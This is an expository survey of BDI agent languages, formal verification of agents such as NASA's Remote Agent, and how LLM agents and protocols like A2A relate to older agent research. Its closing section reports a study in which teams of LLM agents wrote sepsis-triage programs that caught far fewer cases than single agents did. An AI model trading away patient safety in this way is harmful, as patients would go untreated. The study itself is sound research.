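Winikoff called for companies to measure what agents cost and save, starting by replicating this work. Nobody seems to have replicated it, and Logan was still citing the 2006 paper as his example of evidence on productivity. No one has explained why, but the incentives make it unsurprising. A fair test would be expensive. The vendor already had a favourable figure and risked losing it. Academics had more reason to run the test but few industrial partners to run it with. Logan did not ask for such a study. He wanted researchers to judge a language by what developers no longer have to program explicitly, rather than by how long the programming takes or how many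 errors they make.

### What the languages leave to the programmer

Logan argues that even if Benfield's figures were right, BDI languages would need a large class of applications that programmers could write mostly with the languages' core features, and he found little evidence of one. Nearly all BDI languages share two such features. They select a ready-made plan based on the event and the agent's current beliefs, and they try another plan when one fails. The hospital program above uses only these two features.

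By default, most BDI interpreters alternate between intentions without checking whether they interfere, which causes problems when a robot has two jobs. Suppose the robot is carrying samples to the laboratory and pills to a ward on another floor, and the interpreter has chosen the corridor for the first delivery and the lift for the second. The robot drives along the corridor to the laboratory, but before it docks, the interpreter switches to the second delivery and the robot takes the lift. When the interpreter returns to the first delivery, the robot tries to dock at the laboratory from the wrong floor.

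A capable agent would notice the conflict and finish one delivery first. It might also turn down a job, like Logan's example of a taxi that declines a fare to the suburbs because it expects more customers in the centre. An agent with only the core features takes on any goal for which it has an applicable plan, and keeps the goal until it has tried every such plan. Rao and Georgeff had described open-minded agents that drop a plan when their objectives change, but the core features provide no way to program one.

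Programmers can work around these limits. In Jason they can mark a plan as atomic, which stops the interpreter from mixing its steps with those of other plans. An atomic delivery plan would keep the robot on the right floor, but it would also delay any plan for leaving a corridor that has just closed. Programmers can also replace the functions that choose between plans and between intentions. In Jason they have to write these functions, the hardest part of the agent, in ordinary Java code, without a simple list of the agent's current intentions to work with.

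Logan considers a more direct fix, adding a condition to each plan about the agent's other intentions, but rejects it because plans would no longer be independent. At present, a programmer can add a route through the basement without looking at the other routes. With the extra conditions, the programmer would have to work out how the basement route ranks against every other plan for the same goal.

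Researchers had published better solutions, but the popular platforms had not built them into their core. Since 2003 John Thangarajah and colleagues had published methods for detecting when two goals would interfere, and others had worked on scheduling intentions to avoid conflicts. Logan doubts that such decisions vary too much between applications for any language to handle, but points out that if they did, agent languages could contribute little to intelligent behaviour anyway.

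Logan thinks switching to a BDI language is worthwhile only in a few niches, such as military simulation. Simple behaviour takes only slightly longer to code in a mainstream language, and difficult behaviour needs mainstream code either way. A team that switches also has to learn a new style of programming, which may take more time than the language saves.

Logan also rejected the explanation that developers merely needed more time. Object-oriented languages spread when programmers had to build graphical interfaces, which were hard to write in C. They adopted C++ even though its early development tools were much worse than those for C. Simple autonomous vehicles and robots that reason about their tasks should have led developers to adopt agent languages in the same way. But when Logan wrote, developers were already building such systems without agent languages.

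Other techniques were also taking over what agent languages did well. The designers of PRS relied on ready-made plans partly because planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions from scratch, were too slow for a changing environment. Logan estimates that computing power had since grown about 100,000-fold. By 2012 the best planners could solve over half the problems from an international planning competition in less than a tenth of a second. A hospital robot with such a planner could compute a new route whenever a door closed, without anyone having written P2 and P3. Event-driven programming, in which code responds to streams of incoming data, triggers responses in much the same way as BDI plans. It was fast and already part of the model curriculum for computer science degrees. Logan thought event-driven programs could also recover from failed plans, with a little more work.

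The weakest part of Logan's argument is its comparison of programming effort, because he did not time any programmers or interview developers who had tried a BDI language and abandoned it. But his account explains why better tools made so little difference. It also fits the later history of PRS, the old language with a meta-level for choosing between plans. In 2020 Bordini and colleagues reported that roboticists still used PRS and that systems based on it had recently come first and second in logistics competitions. If Logan is right, the other languages were not worth the effort of using because they did not cover the difficult decisions.

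### Reasoning within agents or interaction between them

Winikoff and Logan drew opposite lessons from the same applications. Most of those applications were about coordination, so Winikoff concluded that researchers had neglected interaction. The BDI cycle describes how a single agent reasons, and most languages support several agents only by adding commands for sending and receiving messages. When a courier agent sends a message and carries on working, two activities run at once, and the programmer has to allow for the different orders their steps might occur in.

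Winikoff wanted higher-level constructs that would hide the messages and make some of these errors impossible. One candidate was the social commitment, a record of what one agent owes another, such as a courier's commitment to deliver samples by noon. A program could check whether the commitment still held, however the agents had arrived at it. Another candidate was the team plan, which several agents carry out together. In 2012 he judged that work on these constructs was not ready for real applications.

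Logan replied that this advice risked becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Developers may have concentrated on coordination because the languages gave them little help with intelligent individual agents. The surveys do not establish whether this happened. In Müller's survey, 82 percent of applications focused on the multi-agent level and 9 percent on intelligent agents, but the call for participation had emphasised multi-agent topics.

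Logan also noted that common coordination techniques, such as auctions and game theory, often come with theoretical guarantees and work in any programming language. This helps explain why developers used them without agent languages. It is also a problem for Winikoff's proposal, since a new language for interaction would have to offer something that a library of auction algorithms does not.

### BDI as a supervisor for learned components

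By 2020 machine learning had become the usual way to build many of the abilities autonomous systems need. Bordini and colleagues proposed that some behaviours be learned and that programmers write the high-level decisions in a BDI language. In a hospital, for example, a learned vision system would recognise people, trolleys and wet floors. A BDI program would use that output as beliefs and decide whether to wait, take another route or call for help.

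Their main argument is that people can understand such a program. If a nurse asks why the robot took the lift, the system can answer from its goal, its beliefs and the plan it chose. Its decisions are also easier to verify than those of a learned policy, which is a trained and often opaque rule for choosing actions. They see this as important in medical care and disaster response, where mistakes could be dangerous.

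These advantages don't extend to the learned components. The program can report that the robot entered the corridor because it believed the floor was dry, but not why the vision system took a puddle for a shadow. Any guarantee about the program's decisions also assumes that its beliefs are correct. The paper sets out research aims and does not report on a working system. It repeats Logan's criticism that developers still have to supply much of the sophisticated reasoning, and proposes filling that gap with AI techniques, including planning and machine learning. For example, a learned component might estimate which plan is most likely to succeed.

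### BDI inside mainstream languages

Other researchers have tried to reduce the effort of learning and maintaining a separate language. *Blending BDI Agents with Object-Oriented and Functional Programming with JaKtA* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2024) points out that a stand-alone language needs its own editor support, debugger and other tools. A small community has to maintain these, so the language develops slowly and attracts fewer users.

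Their alternative, JaKtA, provides BDI agents within Kotlin, a mainstream language closely related to Java. A JaKtA program contains beliefs, goals and plans much like Jason's, but it is also valid Kotlin code, so programmers can keep their usual editor and debugger and call any Kotlin library from a plan. But they have to accept Kotlin's syntax, including many curly braces, whereas Jason's designers could choose a notation to suit agents.

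The idea of building on a familiar language has precedents in JACK, which extended Java, and Jadex, which also relied on it. JACK's commercial record gives some reason to think a familiar base helps. Python also has an interpreter for Jason's language, for which Ecosyste.ms lists 11 contributors. In July 2026 a developer released a package that lets PHP programs use Jason. Packagist's *kkphoenix/panteao* (2026) showed 16 installs later that month, but the package was too new for that number to be very informative.

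Embedding a BDI language answers part of Logan's objection. Kotlin programmers have less to learn and can write the rules for choosing between intentions in Kotlin, though they still have to write those rules themselves. Baiardi and colleagues demonstrate JaKtA through examples and a comparison of language features, so it remains unknown whether developers outside the research community would find it worth using.

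## Verifying agent programs: NASA's Remote Agent and the model checkers that followed

Winikoff wrote in 2012 that two unsolved problems hindered the adoption of agents, one of which was the lack of assurance that they would behave acceptably. NASA had faced this problem in the 1990s with an agent that controlled a spacecraft.

### The Remote Agent

The Remote Agent was a program for running a spacecraft without step-by-step commands from the ground. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed it for Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology. A planner turned mission goals into a schedule of tasks, a part called the Executive carried out the tasks, and a diagnosis system detected failures and suggested repairs.

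*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how verification specialists at Ames examined part of the Executive in April and May 1997, while the program was still in development. The Executive ran many tasks at once, so one task might try to turn a camera on while another tried to turn it off. To prevent such conflicts, a task had to lock a property such as "camera on" in a shared table before making it true. A background process, the daemon, compared the table with the spacecraft's actual state. If the camera went off unexpectedly, the daemon was supposed to interrupt every task that relied on it.

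The specialists rewrote this part by hand in the input language of the model checker SPIN. About 3,000 lines of Lisp became a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks and properties. They checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that when a locked property breaks, every task that depends on it ends too. In SPIN's notation, the second requirement was

[] (property_broken -> <> tasks_informed)

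where [] means "always" and <> means "eventually".

SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds. The specialists found five errors. One violated the rule about releasing locks, three violated the rule about broken properties, and one only made the program do some work twice. The developers said they probably would not have found these errors otherwise. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking about one week.

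One of the errors was in the daemon, which slept until something changed and then checked the table. Before going back to sleep, it read a counter to see whether anything else had changed in the meantime. If a change came after the daemon read the counter but before it went to sleep, the daemon missed it. The specialists suggested putting both steps, reading the counter and going to sleep, in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

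On 17 May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1. By the next morning it had achieved 70 percent of its objectives, but then its Executive failed to carry out a command. Two of the Executive's tasks had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One task had checked a counter, found nothing new and gone to sleep, missing a signal that arrived after the check but before the sleep. More than 300 hours of system-level ground testing had never produced this sequence.

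The developers found the cause that afternoon and wrote a patch. The mission team decided not to send it because it needed more testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. On Friday, the Remote Agent achieved its remaining objectives in a six-hour run.

### The same error in unchecked code

The deadlock had the same cause as the daemon's error, but it occurred in another part of the Executive. Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why nobody had checked that part. The 1997 work was a trial of the technology, and the group had neither the mandate nor the resources to cover the whole program. The faulty code was also written after the trial had ended.

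Even a complete check in 1997 would therefore have missed the error. The group would have had to recheck the program as it changed, and with a hand-built model each round could have taken weeks. The trial had, however, revealed a pattern of code that is dangerous wherever it occurs, and people could have looked for that pattern without a model checker. After the failure, members of the Ames group spotted the pattern by reading the code, because they remembered it from the daemon.

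They ran an experiment that weekend to see whether their tools could have found the error. Some of them read the code, extracted about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to colleagues without revealing where they thought the error was. The colleagues built a small model in Java and ran it through Java PathFinder, a new tool that translated Java programs for SPIN. By Sunday morning, SPIN had found the deadlock.

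This was fast, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive. A team checking the program before launch would have had to search many more lines without that clue.

### Checking knowledge and checking beliefs

SPIN's logic has no operators for knowledge, beliefs or goals, so anyone who wants to check an agent's reasons must encode them by hand. Other model checkers include such operators.

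MCMAS, which Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues developed at Imperial College London, checks what agents know and what they can bring about. In MCMAS, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state of the system that looks the same to the agent as the present one. The designer of the hospital's parcel robots might check the property

AG (closed → K(robot, closed))

which means "on every path, at every moment, if the corridor is closed, the robot knows that it is closed". The property is false if a radio message can be late. Just after the desk closes the corridor, the robot's memory is the same as when the corridor was open, so the robot cannot tell the two situations apart. Better plans would not help. Only a change in what information reaches the robot, and when, could make the property true.

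The designer could also check

⟨desk⟩ F empty

which means that the desk has a strategy that eventually empties the corridor, whatever the robots do. This is false if a robot can ignore the desk. It may still be true of the desk and the robots acting together.

MCMAS represents large sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing each state. But the designer still has to describe the agents in MCMAS's own input language. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, note that work of this kind defines agents abstractly, without plans and goals. As with SPIN, the result applies to a handwritten model.

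Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) checks the agent's program itself. It extends Java PathFinder, which by then no longer needed SPIN. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) explains that Java PathFinder runs a program on a special virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. If the interpreter for a BDI language is written in Java with the right toolkit, AJPF can explore every run of an agent on that interpreter. Researchers usually use AJPF with Gwendolen, a BDI language whose plans look much like AgentSpeak's.

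AJPF's logic has operators for an agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and actions (A), and it writes "always" as □ and "eventually" as ◇. For the hospital robot, a designer might check

□ ((B closed ∧ B inside) → ◇ (I leave ∨ ¬B inside))

or, in words, "whenever the robot believes that it is inside a closed corridor, it eventually intends to leave or no longer believes that it is inside". In AJPF, an agent intends something only if it has the goal and has selected a plan for it. If the programmer forgot to write a plan for a robot that is already in the corridor, AJPF would therefore report a run in which the property is false.

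This check would miss the late message, as would any check of beliefs alone. MCMAS's knowledge operator shows that the robot lacks information, while AJPF's belief operator tests whether the robot acts sensibly on the information it has.

### A satellite controller in AJPF

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check a Gwendolen program that flies a satellite in formation with others. Each of the satellite's three thrusters has a spare fuel line, and the agent can switch lines if one bursts. A separate software layer turns measurements such as "fuel pressure is 65.3" into beliefs such as "this thruster is broken". The team had written the program without verification in mind and had already tested it in simulation and on laboratory hardware.

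For the check, they removed everything except the agent and fed it beliefs at random. Each time the agent acted, any belief on a chosen list could arrive or not, and AJPF explored every combination. Two such beliefs give 4 combinations at each action, and eight give 256.

| Thrusters that can fail | Beliefs that can arrive | Combinations at each action | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 seconds |
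| One | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Three | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

Dennis and colleagues checked a different property in each row, so the rows don't isolate the effect of scale. With one faulty thruster, they showed that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, provided that planning, movement and repairs all succeed. With three, they showed only that it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. They could not check the stronger property in that case because AJPF could not build the necessary structure in a reasonable time.

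The work found errors that testing had missed. The team had to add plans for cases where information changes quickly, such as a report of a broken thruster after the agent has given up the manoeuvre, or a thruster that breaks again just after a repair.

In the three-thruster check, AJPF covered fewer than four states a second. SPIN had covered thousands a second on the Remote Agent model, using 1997 computers. The states are not strictly comparable, since AJPF runs a whole interpreter to get from one to the next, but the difference is still enormous. AJPF saves the weeks of translating a program into a model but needs more computing time.

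### Counting an agent's behaviours

Winikoff and Cranefield wanted to know how hard BDI programs are to test, so they counted the different behaviours a program can produce. A behaviour here is the sequence of actions an agent attempts to achieve one goal, along with which of those actions failed.

The count alternates between plans and goals. A plan succeeds only if all its steps succeed, so the numbers of ways its steps can succeed multiply. It can fail at any step, so the ways of failing at each step add up. For a goal, the interpreter picks one of the available plans, and if that plan fails it tries another. Suppose a goal has *j* plans, each of which can succeed in *b* ways and fail in *a* ways. The number of ways the goal can succeed, S, and the number of ways it can fail, F, are then

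S(j) = j × (b + a × S(j − 1)), with S(0) = 0

F(j) = j × a × F(j − 1), with F(0) = 1

In the first formula, the interpreter has *j* plans to choose from. The chosen plan either succeeds, in one of *b* ways, or fails, in one of *a* ways. If it fails, the goal has to succeed with the remaining *j* − 1 plans.

Suppose the hospital robot's goal is to reach a laboratory, and it has one plan that uses the corridor and another that uses the lift. Each plan is a single action that either works or fails, so *a* and *b* are both 1.

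- S(1) = 1 × (1 + 1 × 0) = 1
- S(2) = 2 × (1 + 1 × 1) = 4
- F(2) = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2

The four successes are the corridor alone, the lift alone, the lift after the corridor has failed, and the corridor after the lift has failed. The two failures are the two orders in which both can fail.

Now suppose two laboratories can test the samples. For each laboratory, the robot has a plan with three steps: notify the laboratory, reach it and unload. Reaching it is the goal just counted, which can succeed in four ways and fail in two. The plan can succeed in 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 ways. It can fail in seven ways: one at the notification, two on the way and four at the unloading, since the robot may have arrived in four ways. The delivery goal has two such plans, so *b* is 4 and *a* is 7.

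- S(1) = 1 × (4 + 7 × 0) = 4
- S(2) = 2 × (4 + 7 × 4) = 64
- F(2) = 2 × 7 × 7 = 98

A program with eight actions thus has 162 behaviours. Winikoff and Cranefield wrote a program of the same shape in JACK, ran it with every combination of choices and failures, and also counted 162 behaviours.

Making the delivery goal the middle step of two larger plans adds another layer, and repeating this adds more. The table compares the resulting totals with those for an interpreter that stops as soon as a plan fails.

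| Layers of goals | Actions in the program | Behaviours without retrying | Behaviours with retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 162 |
| 3 | 20 | 38 | 74,130 |
| 4 | 44 | 94 | about 14.1 billion |

Almost all of the growth comes from retrying, which also makes BDI agents robust. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the chance of failure for a larger program with four layers of goals, three plans for each goal and three subgoals in each plan above the lowest level. If each action fails 5 percent of the time, the top goal fails 98 percent of the time without retrying and less than 1 percent of the time with it. Turning retrying off would make the agent easier to test, but would remove a main reason for using a BDI language.

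These trees are more regular than real programs, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed the structure of a 57-goal system that managed business processes at the carmaker Daimler. It has 294,912 successful behaviours without retrying and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with retrying, depending on whether its lowest-level plans have one action or four. At a million tests a second, 3 × 10²⁰ tests would take more than nine million years.

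One objection is that many of these behaviours involve an implausible number of failures. But when Winikoff and Cranefield allowed at most one action in ten to fail, a tree with about 10¹⁰⁷ successful behaviours still had nearly 10⁴⁸. A better objection is that testers rarely try to cover every path. A common minimum is to run every branch of a program at least once, which takes far fewer tests. Winikoff and Cranefield reply that an agent's history affects what its plans do, so a branch that works at the start of a delivery may fail after two other plans have gone wrong.

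When two behaviours lead to the same state, a model checker can explore what follows only once. If the robot reaches the laboratory by lift, for example, the rest of the delivery may be the same whether or not it tried the corridor first. This saves less work when the agent remembers what happened, such as by storing the belief that the corridor is blocked, because the two states then differ. In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged that model checkers for agent programs could still handle only quite small systems.

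### Verifying only the decisions

Dennis and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an autonomous system together with the world around it. They propose to verify only the part that makes the decisions. Instead of proving that nothing bad ever happens,

□ ¬bad

they prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens,

□ B ¬bad

The agent may still cause an accident, but it will not deliberately choose an option that it believes is unsafe. On this view, the agent should be compared with the human pilot or operator it replaces, and judged by whether it makes the decisions a person would make with the same information.

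They also argue against the alternative of modelling the software and its surroundings together as a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete steps with continuous motion. Such a model contains many assumptions about the world that the people who rely on the result may never see, and it scales badly as the decisions become more complex. If engineers verify the agent by itself, they have to state every assumption about the world separately.

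In one simple example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF shows that the robot comes to believe either that it has found the person or that it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues assume that the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the person does not move. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already left.

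This is more honest, and other tools can sometimes justify the assumptions. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each component of an inspection robot a contract stating what it guarantees, and uses AJPF to check that the agent meets its contract. Specialists in control theory can then work on the motors while others work on the agent.

But the satellite's decision-making was already a small part of the whole system, and checking the strongest property was still infeasible with three faulty thrusters. Limiting the check to decisions makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove the state-space explosion.

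The Remote Agent suggests a more serious difficulty. To keep the number of states down, Dennis and colleagues assumed that the satellite's agent reasons instantaneously, so new information arrives only when it acts. The Remote Agent deadlocked because a signal arrived between two steps of a computation, and a check that makes the same assumption cannot find such an error. The fault was in the code that coordinated the Executive's tasks, not in any decision about the mission, so a check of beliefs and goals might also have left that code out altogether.

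### Users and regulators

There seems to be no published account of a company using AJPF or MCMAS on a product it sells. Most of the case studies come from the tools' developers and their academic collaborators. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), for instance, describes a vehicle agent written in Gwendolen, the language AJPF's developers use.

Other researchers have tended to build new checkers rather than adopt an existing one. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reviews four approaches: a translation from AgentSpeak into SPIN's language, the AJPF framework, a checker that uses a language's own interpreter, and a translation of GOAL programs for two other checkers. The interpreter-based checker has been validated only on single agents, and the GOAL translation covers only single-agent programs.

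The barrier is partly technical, since a capable team could not check the property it wanted for three thrusters. It is also partly economic, and faster computers would not remove that part. To use AJPF, a company first has to write its agent in Gwendolen or another language it supports. Few companies use any BDI language, so AJPF's potential market is small. If a lack of assurance had been the main reason companies avoided agents, as Winikoff's diagnosis suggests, AJPF should have drawn some of them to Gwendolen.

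Regulators could create demand for proofs by requiring them, or at least by accepting them in place of tests. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe certification as a process in which developers verify a system against a regulator's essential requirements. Aviation regulators already accept some formal evidence for conventional flight software. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main standard, DO-178C, has let developers replace some tests with formal analysis once they show that the method is sound.

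When an aircraft has no pilot, software takes over judgements that regulators used to assess by examining and licensing people. Webster, Fisher and colleagues tried to turn part of a pilot's obligations into properties that a program can check. They modelled a simple controller and used SPIN to verify it against selected Rules of the Air from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. They then wrote a more advanced controller in Gwendolen and checked it against a small subset of the rules with AJPF.

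They wanted to find out whether formal methods are feasible for certification, and covering a few rules falls far short of certifying an aircraft. Fisher, Dennis and Webster wrote in *Verifying autonomous systems* that methods for certifying such systems were "urgently needed". No regulator appears to have approved an autonomous aircraft based on such a check.

NASA relied on conventional tests rather than proof to qualify the Remote Agent, and treated the 1997 work with SPIN as a feasibility study. The tests uncovered between 100 and 200 bugs over 18 months. Because the Remote Agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. The mission's main protection was that either the ground or the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch the Remote Agent off with a single command. Winikoff and Cranefield recommend similar precautions where mistakes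 would be serious, and point out that surgeons and pilots also work without any guarantee that they will act well in every situation.

Researchers still recommend much the same tools for robots. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes using a BDI agent for a robot's high-level decisions and gives Gwendolen with AJPF as an example of how to verify them. AJPF checks the robot's actual code before deployment, so the check does not slow the robot down. For example, it can check whether the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. The paper also suggests translating such properties into ordinary language, so that people who cannot read temporal logic can judge whether these properties match what the robot is supposed to do.

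## Agents built on large language models, and how little they took from earlier agent engineering

In 2023 the program AutoGPT showed that a large language model could plan tasks and navigate the web by itself. Such programs, called LLM agents, now reach ordinary phone users. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes Huawei using one protocol to connect its operating system's assistant with agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with such assistants so people can start calls and send messages through them.

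Agents built on large language models allow a test of the older methods that was impossible in the 2000s. If those methods stayed niche only because there was little demand for agents, the developers of the new agents should have adopted them.

### Prompts instead of plans

The developer of an LLM agent writes a prompt describing the agent's role and task in ordinary language, and supplies tools, which are functions the model can call. A program called the harness sends the model the prompt and any new event. If the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the model stops calling tools.

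The hospital courier's tools might be driving through the corridor, riding the lift, docking and unloading. If the robot finds the corridor doors locked, the harness adds the error to the text, and the model will probably choose the lift next, although nobody has written a plan for that. An AgentSpeak program needs someone to write the lift plan, but then reliably falls back on it, whereas the model might keep trying the locked doors or unload the samples in front of them.

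Developers also combine LLM agents into teams. Typically an orchestrator, either ordinary code or a lead agent, divides the job and gives each agent a role, much as an analyst using Gaia would have done. In his AAMAS keynote, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) said language models had given "new life to our old dream" of a team of cooperating experts. One example was DeepMind's co-Scientist, whose structure is exactly what researchers imagined decades ago.

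### Where the new protocols came from

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects LLM applications to tools and data. Its developers say they took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, a standard for adding support for programming languages to development tools. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents with one another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists HTTP, JSON-RPC and Server-Sent Events as the existing standards it reuses. All three are general standards for communication between programs and, like the Language Server Protocol, did not come from agent research.

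An agent researcher would still recognise much of A2A. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. FIPA's platforms kept a central directory for the same purpose. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task to the first agent, which can reject it.

Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, call the lightweight design of MCP and A2A a direct response to the problems of earlier approaches, including FIPA's complexity. The protocols' lists of sources give this claim little support. Web developers would have chosen HTTP and JSON-RPC even if they had never heard of FIPA. But engineers seldom put a literature review in a specification, so a missing citation doesn't prove that they were unaware of the older work.

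Company frameworks follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large companies' frameworks cite only machine learning research, pointing to guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

A2A spread quickly. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced more than 150 supporting organisations after one year. That count is weak evidence of adoption by itself, since FIPA had 56 members in June 2002 and its standard still stalled. Support in the main cloud platforms is better evidence. For example, Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced that the company's agent framework could call and host A2A agents.

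### One message in each protocol

FIPA (2002) defined 13 message fields and required only the performative. *Struct Message*, a software library's documentation page on docs.rs, lists eight fields for an A2A message: messageId, role, parts, contextId, taskId, referenceTaskIds, metadata and extensions. In the table, the hospital's dispatcher asks courier 3 to take blood samples to the laboratory.

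| FIPA field | Value in the FIPA message | Nearest equivalent in A2A |
|---|---|---|
| performative | request | None; "role" shows only whether the client or the agent wrote the message |
| sender | dispatcher | None in the message; the dispatcher logs in to the courier's server |
| receiver | courier-3 | None in the message; the address is on the courier's Agent Card |
| reply-to | dispatcher | None in the message; the dispatcher can register a web address for updates |
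| content | deliver(samples, laboratory) | parts: "Please take the blood samples to the laboratory by noon" |
| language | SL, a formal language | None |
| encoding | string | A media type for each part |
| ontology | hospital-transport | None |
| protocol | request protocol | None; all tasks share one life cycle |
| conversation-id | dispatcher-417 | contextId |
| reply-with | order-1 | messageId |
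| in-reply-to | empty in a first message | taskId or referenceTaskIds in later messages |
| reply-by | 10:05 | None |

Both formats leave room for extras. FIPA allowed custom fields with names starting "X-", and A2A has metadata and extensions.

Many of the differences between FIPA's message format and the one in Google Cloud's *Message* documentation are bookkeeping. Google's format leaves addressing to the web connection. FIPA requires the agent that starts a conversation under a protocol to give it an identifier, whereas Google's format requires the server to always supply the contextId and lets the client omit it.

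A2A's lack of a performative matters more. FIPA gave its message types a formal semantics based on what agents believe and intend. An agent that sends an "inform" message intends each recipient to come to believe the content. An A2A courier that receives the words "the corridor is closed" has to work out whether they are a report, a warning or an order to turn round. A2A partly compensates by tracking each task, which can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. An A2A courier marks a task as rejected where a FIPA courier would send a refusal.

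A2A also has no field for an ontology, the shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "samples", so the recipient's language model has to interpret those terms. The sample A2A message in the documentation of Corti, a medical AI company, asks a question in plain English about ICD-10, the international classification of diseases.

### Complaints about reinvention

Agent researchers have objected to how systems built on large language models are labeled. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is often a buzzword for what the field has called AI agents since the 1990s. Chopra (2025), in *What is a Multi-Agent System?*, complains that researchers rebrand applications run by an orchestrator as multi-agent systems. These disputes are partly about names, and a poorly labeled system can still be well built. More practically, Botti worries that developers will miss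 existing work on negotiation, trust and coordination.

La Malfa and colleagues, who include Wooldridge, found only 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that modelled or discussed LLM agents acting at their own pace instead of taking turns. They also found that, of more than 60 papers on emergent behaviour, which appears only when agents interact, just a few defined a clear way to measure it. They cite a survey in which 37 percent of failures in LLM teams came from misalignment or poor coordination between agents.

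The figure of 22 is hard to interpret because La Malfa and colleagues do not say how many works they examined. They mention an outside list of over 1,400 articles for scale, but that is not a count of the works they examined. A2A has since become a common standard, and its designers intended it for long tasks that run in the background. Such tasks bring back the problem of the hospital's late radio message. According to the specification, an attempt to cancel a task may fail because the task has already finished.

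*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) lists ten concepts from agent research. Dignum and Dignum judge that LLM agents lack or rarely use six of them, including norms, negotiation and reputation, and have only crude versions of the other four. They support this with invented examples rather than measurements. In one example, somebody wants to avoid a visitor and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The host's agent should answer only if it already knows, but an LLM agent might try to help by asking the visitor and explaining who wants to know. Older agents could use one type of request for what the other agent already knows and another for asking it to find out. Dignum and Dignum concede that the agent community "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

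### The case for doing without plans and vocabularies

Petrova and colleagues offer the best defence of the new developers. They argue that the main bottleneck had been the agents, which could not reason well enough to support applications that anyone would pay to connect. Shared vocabularies also took a lot of work. In the Agentcities test network, even agents that complied with FIPA's standard needed extra agreements before they could work together. The Semantic Web, a project to label web data for machines to reason about, was hampered by the work of writing the labels and agreeing on them. A language model has learned from text what "laboratory" and "urgent" usually mean, so robots from two manufacturers can cooperate without a joint dictionary. It can also choose the next step without a library of plans.

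A shared vocabulary can settle whether "urgent" means ten minutes or an hour. Without one, two language models may make different but reasonable guesses without producing an error message. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) accepts that ordinary language suits early systems, because people can read and debug it, but argues that its limits become significant as systems grow. La Malfa and colleagues would keep natural language for handling errors and first contact, and use structured messages for routine exchanges.

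A few researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which keeps the BDI cycle but stores beliefs and plans as sentences. A language model decides whether the agent's beliefs imply a plan's context condition. The belief "the doors at both ends are locked" could rule out a plan to use the corridor even if no programmer had linked the two. Developers still have to write the plans. Dignum and Dignum propose putting a traditional agent in charge, letting a language model handle the details of an action, and having the agent check the result. Such work is rare, according to a survey cited in *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which connects language models to an agent toolkit called ASTRA.

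### Teams that check less

Earlier agent researchers held that interaction between agents creates faults of its own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this claim by giving the same job to one LLM agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how far to sacrifice one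 for the other.

The team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one module. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender had to trade page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

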